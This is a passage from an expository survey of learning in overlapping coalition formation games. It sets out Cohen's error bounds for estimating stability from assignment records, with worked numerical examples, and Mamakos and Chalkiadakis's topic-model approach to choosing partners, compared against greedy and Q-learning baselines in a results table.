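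Cohen also states that covering these sizes is sufficient, but this condition seems too weak. The records could include finance teams of every relevant size but none with both consultants 1 and 4, so they would contain nothing about how well those two work together in finance. That could decide whether consultant 4 should join. Records of random assignments avoid this problem if there are enough of them, because every pair then appears together in every room.

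Under Cohen's condition, the gap with detailed feedback is at most

8kn(n + 1) · c · L · √(2(n − 1)) · [(n − 1)/2 + √(n/2)] / √M + ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of consultants, L is the natural logarithm of 4(n + 1)k/δ, and ε is the error from solving the optimisation problem only approximately. The number c is larger when the records rarely show the sizes that matter, and is at most 3 for well-chosen records.

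Sometimes the records show only each consultant's total payoff from all his rooms. Covering the right sizes is then not enough, and Cohen gives a case in which no algorithm can guarantee a gap below 1/20. Overlap adds to the difficulty. If a consultant always attends finance and logistics together, his totals can't show which room he benefits from. The records now have to be at least as informative as c′M records of the assignments that would result if one consultant deviated from a stable outcome. The algorithm treats each total as an equation in the unknown benefits and estimates them by regression. The gap is then at most

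4√(n²kβ/(c′M)) + ε, where √β = 2√(n²k) + √(n²k · log(1 + M/n) + 2L).

Both bounds are very loose. For ten consultants, five rooms, 30,000 records and 99% confidence, the first gives about 21,800 with c = 3, and the second gives about 56 with c′ = 1. But a consultant with nine colleagues in five rooms could never gain more than 45, because benefits lie between −1 and 1. Bringing the first bound down to 1 would take about 14 trillion records. The formulas are more useful for showing how the error shrinks as data is added. Halving it takes about four times as much data.

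Cohen's experiments suggest that the algorithm needs far less data in practice. They used simulated games with 5 to 25 players, 5 to 25 rooms and 100 to 30,000 records. With records of random assignments, the estimated gap fell quickly at first, then more slowly, and became small. With records in which only one player had varied his choice, the gap stayed large. The players in each game chose from a randomly drawn list of bundles, which didn't always include all 2ᵏ − 1.

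### Learning while working together

*Overlapping Coalition Formation via Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (Mamakos and Chalkiadakis, 2018) studies players who learn about their partners by working with them. Each player divides a limited resource among coalitions. The players see what each coalition earns but not the rules that determine it. For example, one rule might add 100 times the fraction of his resource that player 1 contributes, and another might subtract 50 times the average fraction that players 1 and 2 contribute. If player 1 contributes half of his resource and player 2 all of hers, they earn 50 − 37.5 = 12.5.

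Each player looks for patterns by treating past coalitions as documents. If player 1 contributes 3 units, player 2 contributes 1 and they lose 3, the document contains the word for player 1 three times, the word for player 2 once and the word "loss" three times. A *topic model*, a statistical method, then groups words that tend to occur together into topics. A topic in which "gain" is common identifies players who are worth working with as a group.

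In each round, a randomly chosen player proposes several coalitions and asks for a contribution from each member. The others reject coalitions that resemble their bad topics. They choose among the promising ones by solving a knapsack problem, since they don't have enough resources to join them all. A coalition forms only if everybody in it agrees. After each round, all the coalitions dissolve and the players get their resources back.

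Mamakos and Chalkiadakis compared this method with two reinforcement learning methods, which learn from the rewards of past choices. The greedy method stores the most profitable coalitions so far and proposes similar ones. Q-learning keeps a running score for each partner and each coalition size. The table shows the best result for each method with 50 players, 500 hidden rules and 1,000 rounds, averaged over 75 runs.

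| Method | Total value in thousands | Coalitions per player in each round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic model | 119.47 | 25 |
| Greedy | 51.72 | 38 |
| Q-learning | 14.53 | 38 |

Players using the topic model earned more than twice as much as those using the greedy method, while joining fewer coalitions. With 250 players, they earned over 0.1 per unit of resource invested, compared with less than 0.03 under the other methods.

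Mamakos and Chalkiadakis designed both rival methods themselves because they knew of no existing method for this problem. Q-learning was also at a disadvantage because it couldn't keep a score for every possible group. With 50 players, each player could belong to about 563 trillion groups, even without counting different contributions. A single score for each partner can't show that player 2 is valuable when player 3 is also there but causes losses when player 4 is.
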